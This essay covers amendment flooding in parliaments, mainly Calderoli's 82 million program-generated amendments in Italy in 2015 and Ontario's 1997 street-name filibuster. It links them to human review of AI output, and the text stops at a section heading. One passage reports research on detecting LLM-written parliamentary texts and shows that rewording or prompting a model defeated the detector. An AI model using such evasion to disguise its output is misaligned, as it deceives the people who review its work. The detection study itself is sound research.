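# Amendment flooding by software and its lessons for human review of machine-generated volume

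## Amendments, obstruction and the duty to decide each one

Amendment flooding is a way of stalling a bill in a parliament. Opponents file so many amendments, formal proposals to change its text, that the chamber cannot get through them in the time it has. The tactic works because members normally have a duty to accept, reject or rule out every amendment before they can pass the bill. In September 2015 Roberto Calderoli, a leader of Italy's Northern League party and a vice-president of the Italian Senate, filed 82,730,460 amendments to a single constitutional reform. The Local's *82 million amendments stall Renzi's reform* reported that week that a computer program had written them.

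Parliaments have had longer than most institutions to work out how to handle such floods, and they have done so through published rules. Those rules now matter more widely because software can add to almost any backlog of work that needs a human decision.

### The stages of a bill

In parliaments on the British model, a bill goes through three readings. Charlton's *Obstruction in Ontario and the House of Commons* describes the process in two Canadian legislatures. At first reading a member introduces the bill, and nobody may debate or amend it. At second reading the chamber debates the bill's principle and votes on it. A committee then goes through the text clause by clause. The bill returns to the full chamber for the report stage, when every member may propose amendments. At third reading the chamber takes a final vote on the whole bill. It becomes law when the Crown's representative assents,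 which is now a formality.

Elsewhere the order varies. Germany and Brazil send a new bill straight to committee, while Mexico and Jamaica debate it first in the full chamber, according to Rogers's *Parliamentary Rules in Democratic Backsliding and Resilient Design*, a study for the democracy-support organisation International IDEA.

In the Italian Senate, the full chamber holds a general debate on a bill and then takes it article by article. According to the Senate's guide for schools, *Presentazione e votazione degli emendamenti ai disegni di legge*, senators vote on the amendments to an article, then on the article as it then stands, and they vote on the whole bill only after finishing every amendment and every article. A flood of amendments is effective because one unfinished article delays everything after it. Constitutional bills need a second round of voting at least three months later,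 and under rule 123 of the *Rules of the Senate* nobody may propose amendments in that round, so opponents who want to flood such a bill have to do it earlier.

Any senator may propose an amendment, and so may the committee and the government. An amendment can delete an article, replace it, add to it or change a single word. Senators can also propose amendments to amendments. So the number of possible amendments to even a short article has no practical limit.

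### What one amendment costs

Amendments create work before debate begins. The Senate normally prints them and hands them out at the start of a sitting. The Local described a stricter duty to print each amendment on a separate sheet, and cited an estimate by the Italian news agency AGI that Calderoli's batch would use 412 tonnes of paper. That is about five grams a sheet, the weight of ordinary office paper, so the estimate appears to be the number of amendments multiplied by the weight of a sheet, and is not evidence that anyone printed them.

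The presiding officer (the speaker, president or chair who applies a chamber's rules and orders its votes) then checks the amendments. In the Italian Senate, the president can rule out an amendment that strays from the subject, uses improper language, contradicts an earlier Senate decision or makes no real change to the text. The budget committee must also give an opinion on any amendment that would raise spending or cut revenue.

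Debating time grows more with the number of speakers than with the number of amendments, because the Senate holds a single debate on all the amendments to an article. A senator presenting amendments may speak once, normally for up to five minutes, and one other senator from each party group may also have five minutes.

Voting has no such limit. Before each vote, rule 109 ordinarily allows one senator from every group to explain the group's position for up to five minutes. With eight groups in the chamber, these explanations can take up to forty minutes per vote. Ten senators can also demand a roll call, which records how each senator voted. If they ask at the start of a sitting, the demand covers nearly every vote that day. However, identical amendments share one vote, and an amendment falls without a vote if an earlier decision has settled its content. A flood therefore needs amendments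 that differ at least slightly from one another.

### Obstruction and its older forms

Obstruction is the use of procedural rights to delay or prevent a decision rather than to shape it. Its best-known form is the long speech, or filibuster. US Senator Strom Thurmond spoke for 24 hours and 18 minutes against the Civil Rights Act of 1957, an example cited in *Legislatures as Hostages of Obstructionism* (Fasone, 2016), a comparison of the United States, Italy and France. Ending a debate in the US Senate still requires the votes of three-fifths of its members. In Italy, minority groups held what Fasone calls "oratorical marathons" until 1990, when parliament began to give each bill a fixed amount of time.

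Repeated procedural motions serve the same purpose. In the Italian Senate, seven senators can require the president to check that enough members are present for a valid vote. If there are too few, the president must suspend the sitting for at least twenty minutes or end it for the day. A group that requests these checks when attendance is low can use up an afternoon without debating the bill.

None of this breaks the rules, so it is hard to punish. Erskine May, the standard handbook on British parliamentary procedure, says that a member who uses the right to speak purely to obstruct is technically not guilty of disorderly conduct. Such a member may still be in contempt of the House, and the chair may then "name" the member for punishment. Writing in 1997, Charlton counted only four such namings in Britain, none in the previous seventy years.

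Obstruction is also hard to identify. The political scientist C.E.S. Franks, whose definition Charlton adopts, places the line where dissent "has no other purpose than to delay", but a chamber can observe only conduct, not motive. Charlton tried to get round this by measuring time. In Ontario at least 80 percent of government bills in every legislature from 1975 to 1990 needed less than two hours of debate at second reading; between 1990 and 1995 only 47 percent did. The average time the chamber spent on a bill rose from just under two hours to almost six. A rise in obstruction could explain these figures, but so could a run of more controversial bills, and Charlton concedes that the case holds only if one applies Franks's criteria uncritically. *Report on the Role of the Opposition in a Democratic Parliament* (Nussberger, Özbudun and Sejersted, 2010) repeats the scholar Philip Laundy's remark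 that one group's "determined opposition" can easily look like "irresponsible obstruction" to another.

### Why parliaments tolerate it, and what the majority says in reply

A minority usually loses the votes that matter, so delay is one of the few things it can bargain with. Fasone describes the filibuster as an extraordinarily powerful bargaining tool for individual American senators. Even the threat of delay can change a government's plans. In 1992 Ontario's government limited itself to 40 priority items for the coming session and set 49 others aside, largely because it expected the opposition to take up the chamber's time.

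Delay also draws public attention to a bill, because obstruction makes news. Fasone thinks this matters most in countries where a minority has no other means of opposing a bill, such as the right to refer it to a constitutional court. Some constitutions let a minority delay a bill. In Denmark, two-fifths of parliament can postpone a bill's final reading by up to twelve days to give the opposition time to start a public debate. In Sweden, just over one-sixth of those voting can impose a twelve-month delay on certain bills that affect fundamental rights. Both delays have a time limit, unlike the delay caused by a flood of amendments. In a report for the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, Nussberger and colleagues treat such rights to delay as a proper safeguard if parliaments use them sparingly.

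A more defensive reason to tolerate obstruction is that a government can use the tools that curb it to silence critics. Rogers describes how the Polish parliament capped speeches at 30 seconds during the country's democratic decline. Calderoli made a similar argument in 2015 against a reform that would have replaced the Senate with a much weaker chamber of regional representatives, saying that "every means are permitted, including this one, when it comes to saving democracy". Like the Northern League, dozens of members of Prime Minister Matteo Renzi's own party opposed the bill, according to TASS's *Italian opposition presents 82 million amendments to constitution reform bill* (2015).

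The majority replies that voters elected a parliament to decide things. Fasone argues that a legislature which puts off necessary measures indefinitely violates its constitution, and that it must organise its work so that laws pass "in due time". The classic warning comes from Poland in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when any one nobleman in the national assembly could veto its decisions. In German and the Scandinavian languages, "Polish parliament" still means an assembly that cannot decide anything.

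Fasone adds that obstruction tends to hurt the institution the minority wants to defend. When a chamber cannot act, the government finds a way round it. Italian governments came to rely on decree-laws, which ministers issue and parliament must then convert into statute within 60 days. Fasone also blames the lack of a fast procedure for ordinary bills, but obstruction does seem to weaken parliament. Rogers reaches a similar view, that too much room for obstruction gives the majority an excuse to clamp down.

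Both claims are reasonable, and for most of parliamentary history a chamber could leave the conflict between them unsettled, because obstruction was tiring and that limited how much of it members could do.

### What software changed

When people had to write amendments themselves, the work involved limited how many they could produce. Other forms of obstruction have similar limits. A senator who holds up a bill with a 24-hour speech has to speak for all 24 hours, and a demand for a head count needs seven senators in the room. To write an amendment, somebody had to find a passage, think of a change and put it into proper form, which took about as much effort as the chamber would spend dealing with the result. The two were never quite equal, since each minute of voting takes a minute from everyone present.

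Amendment counts were already fairly high. Fasone reports more than 2,400 amendments to an Italian education bill in 2015 and more than 3,000 to a French economic reform the same year. Calderoli's batch was about 27,000 times as large as the French one. Once a program exists to write amendments, producing another takes almost no effort, but deciding on it takes as much work as before.

Suppose that the Senate had dealt with each of the 82,730,460 amendments in one minute, with no speeches and no breaks:

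82,730,460 minutes ÷ (60 × 24 × 365.25) ≈ 157 years

At eight hours a day, every day of the year, the senators would need about 472 years to vote on every amendment. Even at one second per amendment, they would need more than two and a half years of continuous voting, and the author could cancel out the time saved by letting the program run longer. The batch did not stop the reform, and La Gazzetta del Mezzogiorno later described it as an unsuccessful effort at obstructionism. It failed because the Senate did not have to vote on each amendment separately.

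Many institutions outside parliament also had systems that, without anyone thinking about it, "relied on the difficulty of writing and cognition to limit volume", as Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders put it in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), an essay on Schneier on Security. Generative AI has removed that difficulty. The essay also argues that easier writing has benefits, because wealthy people have always been able to hire someone to put their views into persuasive prose, and now nearly everyone can have that help. A small party with few staff can likewise get help drafting serious amendments. A large number of submissions is therefore a reason to examine them more closely, but it isn't evidence of bad faith.

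A review queue holds items that need a human decision before they take effect. The queue's default determines whether an item that nobody reviews stays blocked or goes through. In the Senate, an amendment that nobody examined didn't change the bill, but it still delayed it because the final vote had to wait. If unreviewed items go through by default, a flood causes no delay, and the danger is that bad items get past the reviewer.

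An overseer is a person responsible for checking, approving or stopping what an AI system does or produces. The system can produce text, code or requests for permission much faster than the overseer can read them, so the queue can outgrow the hours available for review even when nobody means to obstruct anything.

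## What makes a batch of amendments a machine-made flood

Roberto Calderoli's program made near-copies of amendments that a person had written. In August 2015 he told reporters that he had "a small program" that could turn one base text into tens of thousands of variants. "You change a word, an article, a number," he said, as quoted in Overpress' *Reform of the Senate* (2015). Overpress noted that website builders already knew the trick as article spinning, which meant rewording copied pages just enough for a search engine to treat them as new. Many such pages ranked near the top of Google's results until it changed its algorithm in 2010.

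Mattia Feltri gave a fuller description in La Stampa the following month, in an article that Blitz Quotidiano excerpted. The program consisted of three linked algorithms, which Calderoli based on his years of writing amendments and looking for ways to multiply them. It made a new amendment each time it moved a comma to a different place in a sentence. It also replaced words, so an amendment that said "pear" would be written again with "fruit" and then with "vegetable". The news agency Adnkronos mentioned changes as small as a single letter. Calderoli kept the program itself hidden, so these descriptions rest largely on what he chose to tell people.

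### From half a million to 82 million

The Northern League filed about 510,000 amendments in committee in August, though press figures differ slightly. Blitz Quotidiano attributed 513,449 to Calderoli alone, while Reuters' *Italian government sets up showdown on Senate reform* reported more than 514,000 from all parties, with only a few thousand from outside the League.

Even this smaller batch was a lot of work for the Senate. One printed copy would have filled 100 volumes of 1,000 pages each, and printing a set for all 321 senators would have cost €930,900. The Senate planned to give most senators digital copies instead. It assigned 150 people to the batch, with an early target of cataloguing 50,000 amendments. The government then took the bill to the full chamber before the committee had finished with it.

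In August, Calderoli gave forecasts of one million and six and a half million amendments for the next round, and by September he was forecasting tens of millions. On 23 September he filed 82,730,460. According to *La composizione delle Giunte per il regolamento e il loro (scarso) coinvolgimento* (Bartolucci, 2015), he delivered them on a CD-ROM. He later withdrew those aimed at the bill's first two articles, which left about 72 million.

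He defended the batch in the chamber on 29 September, the day the Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, refused it. According to the verbatim record, Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2015), he argued that neither the constitution nor the Senate's rules forbid obstruction, and that politicians cannot call it democracy when they are in opposition and subversion when they are in power. He conceded that 85 million amendments, the rounded figure senators were using, might be abnormal, but asked whether it was not also abnormal for a government to bring a constitutional reform to the chamber when the committee had barely begun to discuss it. He had a point, although his own half a million amendments were a large part of why the committee got no further.

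### The arithmetic of one sentence

The number 82,730,460 is less impressive than it looks. Suppose that a sentence has one place where either of two wordings will do. That gives two versions. A second such place gives four, a third gives eight, and *n* independent places give 2ⁿ:

2¹⁹ = 524,288

2²⁷ = 134,217,728

Nineteen two-way choices would have been enough to generate the August batch, and 27 would have covered the September batch with more than 50 million versions to spare. The second batch was about 160 times as large as the first but would have needed only eight more choices. Fewer choices are needed when each has more options. For example, eight choices with ten options each give 100 million versions.

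Here is an invented example with four choices:

Senators [remain / stay] in office for [five / six] years [comma / no comma] from the day of their [election / appointment].

Four choices with two options each produce 16 versions of an amendment. Only two of the choices, the length of the term and its starting date, affect the law, so the 16 versions contain four proposals, each in four wordings. With 27 such choices, of which the same two affect the law, there are still only four proposals, but each comes in 2²⁵ wordings, or about 33.6 million.

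A batch of this kind takes very little text to describe. One page has room for the template, the 27 pairs of alternatives and an instruction to take every combination. Calderoli's amendments dealt with many parts of the bill, so he must have used more than one template, though he doesn't seem to have revealed how many. If he used 1,000, each would need about 82,730 versions, which takes 17 two-way choices. The description might then run to 500 pages, which a committee could still read.

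That is why the items are nearly worthless as separate proposals. A senator who has decided on the term and the starting date already knows how to vote on every version. The chamber could settle the whole template in 28 votes, one on the sentence and one on each pair of alternatives. A few combinations might deserve their own vote, since a senator might accept six years only if the term starts at the election, but nobody's view of the term depends on the comma. Since all the versions rewrite the same sentence, at most one of them can end up in the bill.

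One version of each template may be as good as any other amendment, and a large batch can hide a real proposal.

A League source told La Stampa that the solution to the dispute was somewhere in the pile and that Grasso would find it if he looked. Feltri guessed that the source meant a few articles with hardly any amendments, where the opposition wanted real votes. In the chamber, Senator Renato Schifani asked Grasso to keep any new ideas from the amendments he was refusing. Grasso replied that reading them at a minute each would take 17 years. Calderoli corrected the figure to 161 years, saying he had used the algorithm to check.

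### Number, similarity and intent

A flood is a batch of submissions whose volume exceeds what reviewers can examine and whose items add little to one another. In the debate of 29 September, senators argued over how to recognise one, and between them they appealed to the number of amendments, their lack of new content, their machine authorship and the intent behind them. These tests give different answers in hard cases:

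| Batch | Large number | Similar items | Machine-written | Meant to delay | Flood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calderoli's 82,730,460 amendments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Thousands that differ only in a street name | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Probably | Yes |
| 10,000 that are all different and all sensible | Yes | No | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| One sincere amendment written by a chatbot | No | No | Yes | No | No |
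| Thousands of near-copies typed by hand | Yes | Yes | No | Probably | Yes |

The number of amendments is the easiest sign to check, but the limit is hard to set. Vito Crimi of the Five Star Movement warned that a future president could call 1,000 amendments too many if only a day were available, or 100 if there were only a few hours. Carlo Martelli, from the same party, compared the problem to safe levels of lead in drinking water, where the law has to give a figure. If 500,000 amendments were acceptable and 85 million were not, he asked, would 43 million be all right?

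Grasso answered that his limit was the date of the final vote, 13 October, not a number of amendments. Measuring a batch against the time available makes sense, but his decision did not follow that standard. He let about 383,500 amendments stand, mostly because the committee had already received them. At a minute each, they would have taken 266 days without a break, and he had two weeks.

A count also doesn't measure quality. At the same speed, 10,000 sensible amendments would take 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour days. A chamber may well not have that much time and will need some way to choose among them, but rejecting them all as a flood would waste useful work.

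Similarity comes closer to what makes a flood objectionable, provided that it means similarity of effect. Changing "may" to "must" alters one word and can reverse the point of a clause. The street names that opponents of a bill used in Toronto in 1997 are a harder case because a street name, unlike a comma, decides which residents the amendment affects. The amendments still form a flood if nobody has a reason to treat one street differently from the next. But an amendment that would close a street with a hospital on it deserves its own hearing. Similarly, if someone proposed every fine from €1,000 to €2,000 in steps of one euro, all 1,001 amendments would have different legal effects, but no chamber needs 1,001 decisions to choose a fine.

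A good test is whether a reviewer who has decided one item needs to think afresh about the next. Schifani proposed something like it when he said he read Grasso's refusal as based on the amendments' lack of new content. But someone has to read the content to apply this test, and Grasso had refused the batch because he could not read it.

Intent is even harder to establish. Luigi Zanda, who led the Democratic Party's senators, said that nobody files 85 million amendments in order to have them discussed. He added that Calderoli's publicly declared aim was to use their mass to win parts of the reform that he cared about. That sounds more like bargaining than delay for its own sake. FIRSTonline reported that on the day of the filing Calderoli waited until 8:30 for contact with the majority and submitted the amendments only when none came. Martelli saw nothing wrong with this and told the majority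 to find out what Calderoli wanted in exchange.

Bartolucci doubts that delay was the main purpose. Far fewer amendments, well drafted and aimed at the points that divided the Democratic Party, could have damaged the reform more, whereas a batch this large was bound to provoke a firm response and make the news. Calderoli talked about his plans more openly than most obstructors would, yet observers still disagree about his aim. Intent is also a poor guide to whether an amendment is good, since a member can file excellent amendments purely to waste time.

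### Machine authorship as a test

Zanda wanted senators to file only amendments they had personally written, read and signed by hand. Otherwise, he said, any of more than 300 senators could submit millions or even billions. Calderoli replied that his committee amendments carried a certified electronic signature, which the rest of the public administration accepts. Grasso did not rely on the lack of handwritten signatures, but Bartolucci suggests the Senate might do well to require handwritten signatures in future.

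A rule requiring handwritten signatures could work, mainly by limiting volume, since nobody could sign 82 million amendments by hand. It would not show who wrote them, because a senator can sign a chatbot's text as easily as their own.

Canadian MPs have since argued over whether AI wrote a batch of amendments. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) measured the use of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, in Swedish and British parliamentary texts. To train a detector for each language, they needed human and machine texts on the same subjects. They took 1,400 Swedish motions and 1,400 British written statements from before 2022, when few people outside the field used LLMs. Google's Gemini summarised each text, and a model wrote a new text from the summary alone. Gemini wrote all the Swedish versions,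 while Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini each wrote half of the English ones.

The detectors work by adding up weights. Every word, and every pair of neighbouring words, has a weight that is positive if it is more typical of the machine texts and negative if it is more typical of the human ones. The score of a text is

s = α + Σ wᵢfᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of a word or pair, fᵢ is its value in the text and α is a constant. A score of zero or more means "machine". In English, "United Kingdom" pushes the score up and "UK" pushes it down, but the result normally depends on a large number of words together.

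On paragraphs that the researchers had kept out of training, the detectors were right 95.0 percent of the time in English and 97.2 percent in Swedish. They wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the human paragraphs in English and 4.3 percent in Swedish. They did much better on whole texts, with a single false alarm per country among the texts from 2021 (for Sweden, the 2021–22 session). The researchers then applied them to newer texts, first as a whole and then paragraph by paragraph, leaving out paragraphs where the score was too close to zero:

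| Texts | Flagged as a whole | At least one paragraph flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% |
| Britain, January to April 2026 | 2.12% | 15.45% |
| Sweden, 2021–22 | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| Sweden, 2025–26 | 6.47% | 9.43% |

Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* estimates that about 300 of the roughly 3,000 Swedish motions in the latest session were written with AI help, with no significant differences between parties. None of the texts disclosed any use of AI.

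The Swedish whole-text figures are the most convincing because they start near zero. The British paragraph figures need more caution because they had already risen to 3.51 percent in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in November of that year, so chatbots probably don't explain all of the increase. Even so, it seems clear that members of parliament and their staff now use AI for some of their ordinary writing, which is very different from flooding a chamber with amendments.

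The method has serious problems as a test for amendments. Many amendments are a single line, but the method ignores paragraphs of fewer than about 30 words, and the researchers left out Swedish motions shorter than 2,000 characters, which removed more than half of the recent ones. The method also strips out punctuation before scoring, so amendments that differed only in their commas would get the same score. It detects the style of a chatbot, which Calderoli's program did not have, and a person wrote his base texts, so it might well have classed much of his batch as human.

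At their error rates for single paragraphs, the detectors would wrongly flag about 430 of every 10,000 human-written, paragraph-length amendments in Swedish and 620 in English. A stricter threshold brings false alarms close to zero, but at one such setting the English detector could not classify about 18 percent of the texts from 2021.

Avoiding detection may not be difficult. When Suvanto and colleagues replaced seven words and phrases in a machine-written sentence, its score fell from 13.6 to 2.94, which still counted as machine text. When they asked Gemini to make the sentence sound more human, some versions scored about −0.3 and passed, although they were much shorter. The researchers tested only one sentence and say the question needs more work.

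Even with better detectors, a rule against machine authorship would reject a sincere amendment that a member wrote with a chatbot and accept thousands of near-copies typed by staff. Machine authorship is a bad reason to refuse a batch, though it might be a reason for a clerk to look at the batch more closely.

### When every item reads differently

Calderoli's batch was easy to recognise because its sentences matched almost word for word. A language model can remove that clue. Someone could ask it for 10,000 amendments that all extend senators' terms to six years, each with a different structure and vocabulary. The request would still be a short description of the whole batch, but a reader could no longer work it out by comparing the texts.

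Amendments are easier to compare than essays or letters because each one has to specify a change to the bill. A reviewer can ignore the phrasing and compare what the law would say if each amendment passed. If all 10,000 would make it say "six years", they amount to one proposal, but a person or a program has to understand every text to find that out.

A flood is much harder to recognize if the model also varies the substance, for example by giving each amendment a different but plausible exemption, deadline or reporting duty. The batch would then look just like the 10,000 sensible amendments in the table, and some of its items might really improve the bill. The member who filed them may not have read them, so asking that member which ones matter might not help. The chamber could still compare the size of the batch with the hours it has left, but it would not know which amendments to read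 first.

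## Voting on every amendment in the Toronto filibuster of 1997

In a sitting that ran from 2 to 11 April 1997, the Legislative Assembly of Ontario voted one at a time on nearly all of about 12,000 opposition amendments to a single bill. The Italian Senate would decline to do the same eighteen years later. More than 8,000 of the Ontario amendments differed only in the name of a street.

Bill 103 merged the seven municipal governments of Metropolitan Toronto into one city. Premier Mike Harris's Progressive Conservative government introduced it in December 1996, and it passed second reading on 30 January, according to myparliament.ca's *City of Toronto Act, 1997*. The Liberals and the New Democratic Party (NDP) wanted the government to withdraw it, citing a referendum in which voters had rejected the merger. They did not have the votes to defeat it. On the morning of 10 April, the clerks counted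 50 government members, 15 Liberals and seven NDP members in the chamber.

### A limit on debate but not on votes

The government had already restricted debate through a time allocation motion, which sets a timetable for a bill. According to Decker in *Legislative Assembly, Ontario*, the motion allowed one hour for the committee of the whole, in which all members sit as a committee to go through a bill clause by clause. The chair then had to put every remaining question to a vote. Members had to file their amendments by 2 p.m. on the day the committee began.

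According to *Institutional Change and the Political Process* (McDonald, 2005), the NDP wrote time allocation into Ontario's rules in 1992, when it was in government and Harris's Conservatives were obstructing. Harris had once used up an afternoon by introducing a bill whose title named every lake, river and stream in the province.

Time allocation works well against long speeches, but the motion on Bill 103 set no limit on the number of amendments and required the chair to put each one to a vote. The opposition could therefore stop debating and still delay the bill for as long as the voting lasted.

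When the committee opened, the NDP's Tony Silipo listed the sections his party wanted to amend and mentioned "8,000-plus amendments" to subsection 24(4), according to the verbatim record, the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *36th Parliament, 1st Session* (1997). "Eight thousand?" asked a colleague from his own party. Silipo said yes, and added about 700 to section 30, most of which proposed different dates for the law to take effect. The Liberals had about 2,000 similar amendments concerning heritage streets, and the government had 28 amendments.

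Each of the NDP's street amendments would have required consultation with the residents of one street about regulations that might affect them. By later accounts, the party produced them with mail merge, the word-processor function that prints one letter many times with a different name and address in each copy. A duplicate in the street list supports this. The Legislative Assembly of Ontario transcript for 7 April records that the committee voted on Old Orchard Grove and then, immediately afterwards, on "Old Orchard Grv". Rosario Marchese of the NDP noticed that they were the same street and withdrew the duplicate. A program filling a template from a list would miss such a duplicate, which somebody typing the amendments one by one would probably have caught.

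The NDP used mail merge, a cruder method than the program Roberto Calderoli described in 2015. Its template had one blank, for a street name, so the template could produce only one amendment for each street in Metropolitan Toronto.

### Reading only the street name

Every amendment came up twice. In the first round, the chair read it out, called for ayes and nays, and announced which side seemed to have won. If members wanted a recorded vote, the chair deferred it to a second round at the end.

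Members also appealed the chair's rulings more than twenty times. Each appeal stopped the committee while the Speaker, Chris Stockwell, came in to decide it, usually after hearing all three parties and taking a recess.

The most important appeal came on Sunday 6 April, when the committee had been reading amendments aloud in full for four days. The government argued that this was unnecessary because the time allocation motion treated all the amendments as already moved. Stockwell took about three and a half hours to answer. The Legislative Assembly of Ontario's official minutes, *Votes and Proceedings* (1997), record his ruling. He agreed with the chair that an amendment could count as moved without counting as read. Members had a right to know what they were voting on, and only the reading let everyone learn what an amendment said, because Ontario did not require advance notice of every amendment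 in committee or give all members a printed copy.

Stockwell then set out a faster way to protect the same right. Every member would receive a copy of the common wording with the street name left out, and the chair would read only the name before each vote. He limited this to the remaining NDP amendments to subsection 24(4), said it set no precedent, and added that he was not finding the amendments frivolous.

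The shortcut loses no information. A member who has the common wording on paper and hears "Old Orchard Grove" can reconstruct the whole amendment. Reading the full text again would only repeat words the member already has. The saving is large, though, because the common wording reportedly ran to about 220 words. At 150 words a minute, reading the whole list in full would have taken

8,000 × 220 ÷ 150 ≈ 11,700 minutes, or about 196 hours

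At two seconds per street name, the full list would take about four and a half hours. The list was alphabetical, and the committee had reportedly only just reached the letter E when Stockwell ruled. By the next day it had reached Old Orchard Grove.

The method depends on the texts being identical apart from the street name. If the NDP had changed one other word in one of the 8,000 amendments, members would have voted on something different from what they had on paper. Somebody therefore has to compare the texts first. This is tedious for a clerk, but a computer can easily do it by deleting the street names and checking that the rest is identical.

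Two days later the government asked to shorten the reading of the Liberal amendments in the same way, and Stockwell refused. He said their wording varied in more than one place, so the margin for error was greater. Annamarie Castrilli, a Liberal, later explained that each amendment had three and sometimes four pieces of information to fill in. According to Frances Lankin of the NDP, the government had asked for only the city and the street to be read out. If Castrilli and Lankin were both right, the short reading would have left out at least one of those pieces. The chair could have read all three or four and still saved time, but Stockwell seems to have been more worried about confusion among tired people.

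He was more willing to shorten the process when he found fault with the amendments themselves. On the same day he threw out a series that would have exempted municipalities the bill did not cover, saying that they only repeated what the bill already provided. He also confirmed that the Speaker could rule similar amendments out of order as a series rather than one by one. Ontario's rules therefore let him reject a batch of inadmissible amendments in one decision, but the committee had to vote on every admissible one.

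### The attempt to vote on 8,000 amendments at once

The second round began on 10 April, under a procedure all the parties had agreed to the day before. Voting would run in four-hour blocks, with a recess after each. The clerks would count each party's members at the start of a block. After that, one party's house leader or whip would call "aye" and another's would call "nay", and the clerks would give the chair the totals. Once the first vote of a block was over, members could leave their seats for the lobbies. The presiding officer would change every two hours.

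David Tilson, a government member, wanted to go further and put all 8,000 street amendments to a single vote. He said that grouping them would reduce the voting "to hours, as opposed to days or weeks", according to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario transcript for 10 April. Members had brought sleeping bags, and staff had been away from their families for more than a week. Canada's federal House of Commons let its Speaker combine amendments, and a federal Speaker had said in 1987 that the chair must use its discretion when the rules offer no solution.

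Bud Wildman, the NDP's house leader, replied that the House of Commons could do this because it had adopted a rule allowing it, and Ontario had not. Members could group amendments by unanimous consent, but his party would not give it. He also argued that every amendment concerned different people and so deserved its own decision. Castrilli added that, under a standard Canadian authority on procedure, it was not the chair's business whether a government's bills were moving fast enough.

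Stockwell sided with the opposition. He noted that presiding officers at Westminster, in Ottawa and in Quebec could select amendments, but only because their written rules allowed it. He also found a 1994 case in Ontario in which the government had asked to vote on amendments in three packages. One member objected, so the committee had to vote on them separately until everyone agreed. Stockwell accepted that a Speaker might one day have to impose a solution on a chamber that could not function, but he said of this one, "We are moving at a painfully slow pace but we are proceeding."

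In this round he again let the chair read only the street names, this time because members had by now heard enough of the street amendments to know what they were voting on.

The ruling was legally sound. Grouping the amendments would have taken time from the opposition but done little harm to anyone's understanding of them, since no member had suggested a reason to consult one street and not another. Wildman's point about different residents is true, but it supports consulting everybody, which one amendment could have proposed.

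The committee finished on the evening of 11 April. Less than 37 and a half hours passed between 8 a.m. the previous day and the House's adjournment at 9:25 p.m., including the argument over grouping and the recesses. The 8,000 street amendments and 2,000 Liberal ones alone would leave under 14 seconds for each vote. Nobody can consider a proposal in that time, and the agreed procedure did not require members to. Every amendment got a vote, but by the end only the whips were making decisions. The House then adopted the committee's report by 51 votes to 18.

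### Cafon Court

One street amendment passed, for Cafon Court, a small street in Etobicoke. By later accounts, tired government members failed to shout it down on 4 April, and the chair declared it carried. The chair judges a voice vote by ear, so an amendment can pass if its opponents are not heard.

The opposition took advantage of this. On 10 April Wildman told the committee that Cafon Court would be part of the law if the bill passed. He argued that the majority had plainly shown it did not intend to treat all the streets alike, so nobody could assume that one vote would suit them all. When Steve Gilchrist, a government member, began to object that his side had done no such thing, Wildman reproached him for disrespecting the Speaker. Tilson accepted that the amendment had passed and offered to leave it out of the group. The government reportedly cancelled the amendment later with one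 of its own.

The safeguards did little to prevent the mistake. It happened two days before Stockwell shortened the reading, so members had presumably heard the full text. The second round might have served as a check, but it covered only amendments for which someone had requested a recorded vote. The Cafon Court amendment, the only one that needed a second look, had carried without such a request and was therefore left out.

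Until then the main danger of the flood had been delay. Cafon Court shows that a flood can also wear reviewers down until they approve something they meant to reject. The two problems can call for opposite remedies, since faster review reduces delay but may well produce more mistakes.

Very careful reviewers are still exposed to this. If the chance of a slip on any one item is *p*, the chance of at least one slip in *n* items is

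1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

One error in 8,000 is an accuracy of 99.99 percent, which would be very good in most jobs. But at that rate, a batch of 8,000 has about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one error, compared with about 1 percent for a batch of 80. These figures assume a constant error rate, but fatigue would raise it as the hours pass, which is also a concern for people who review the output of AI systems. A single case can't show how much exhaustion contributed to the Cafon Court error, since someone fully rested might also miss one in 8,000.

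The consequences were mild because the mistake was public, the opposition had good reason to announce it, and the amendment only gave a few residents a consultation. Someone trying to get a harmful provision into the law would have kept quiet about it.

The procedure for the second round probably helped to prevent a repeat, although the parties seem to have designed it mainly for comfort and speed. It assigned named people to say "nay", provided regular breaks and changed the person in the chair every two hours. Each party then needed only its whip, instead of dozens of weary members, to stay alert.

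### What changed afterwards

On 2 June 1997, less than two months after the filibuster, the government began a review of the assembly's rules, led by a backbencher, John Baird. McDonald presents the flood of amendments as one of the crises that led to the review. The change McDonald describes in most detail allowed two "sessional days" in one calendar day. Bills had to spend a certain number of sessional days before the House, so an extra evening session could make the final vote happen sooner. Ontario borrowed the idea from British Columbia, but left out the second question period that ministers there had to face in return.

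In April, by contrast, the opposition had stretched one sessional day across ten calendar days. The official minutes list the whole sitting under 2 April. On its ninth day, the government's house leader, David Johnson, compared it to the film *Groundhog Day*.

The two sides never agreed on what had happened. Harris defended the review by borrowing a reporter's phrase about "tomfoolery as opposed to the business of the House". Lankin saw the new rules as retaliation by a government that disliked criticism. "You thought there was too much debate on the megacity," she told ministers, using the popular name for the merged Toronto. McDonald writes that one could equally argue that the new rules restored the government's ability to get its business done or that they cut debate short for the sake of efficiency, and that people's answers mostly depend on which side of the House they sit on.

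Jim Bradley, a Liberal, predicted at the time that no future government would undo the changes, because governments like the convenience. Eight years later, with the Liberals in office, McDonald judged that Bradley had been right.

Extra sessional days would have done little against another 12,000 amendments, since the committee would still have had to vote on each one. Stockwell had lacked the remedy, a written rule allowing the chair to select or combine amendments, and McDonald's account of the 1997 changes does not mention one.

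## The presiding officer's power to refuse or select

In Toronto, Chris Stockwell would not shorten the voting without a written rule that allowed it. The Italian Senate had no rule about the number of amendments either, but on 29 September 2015 Pietro Grasso refused to accept about 72 million unread amendments for examination. In a selection, the chair looks at what members have submitted and chooses, by stated criteria, what they will debate and vote on. The chair of Canada's House of Commons did this in 2024, leaving out 70 of 207 proposed changes to a bill under a written test that the House had adopted 23 years earlier.

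### Refused without examination

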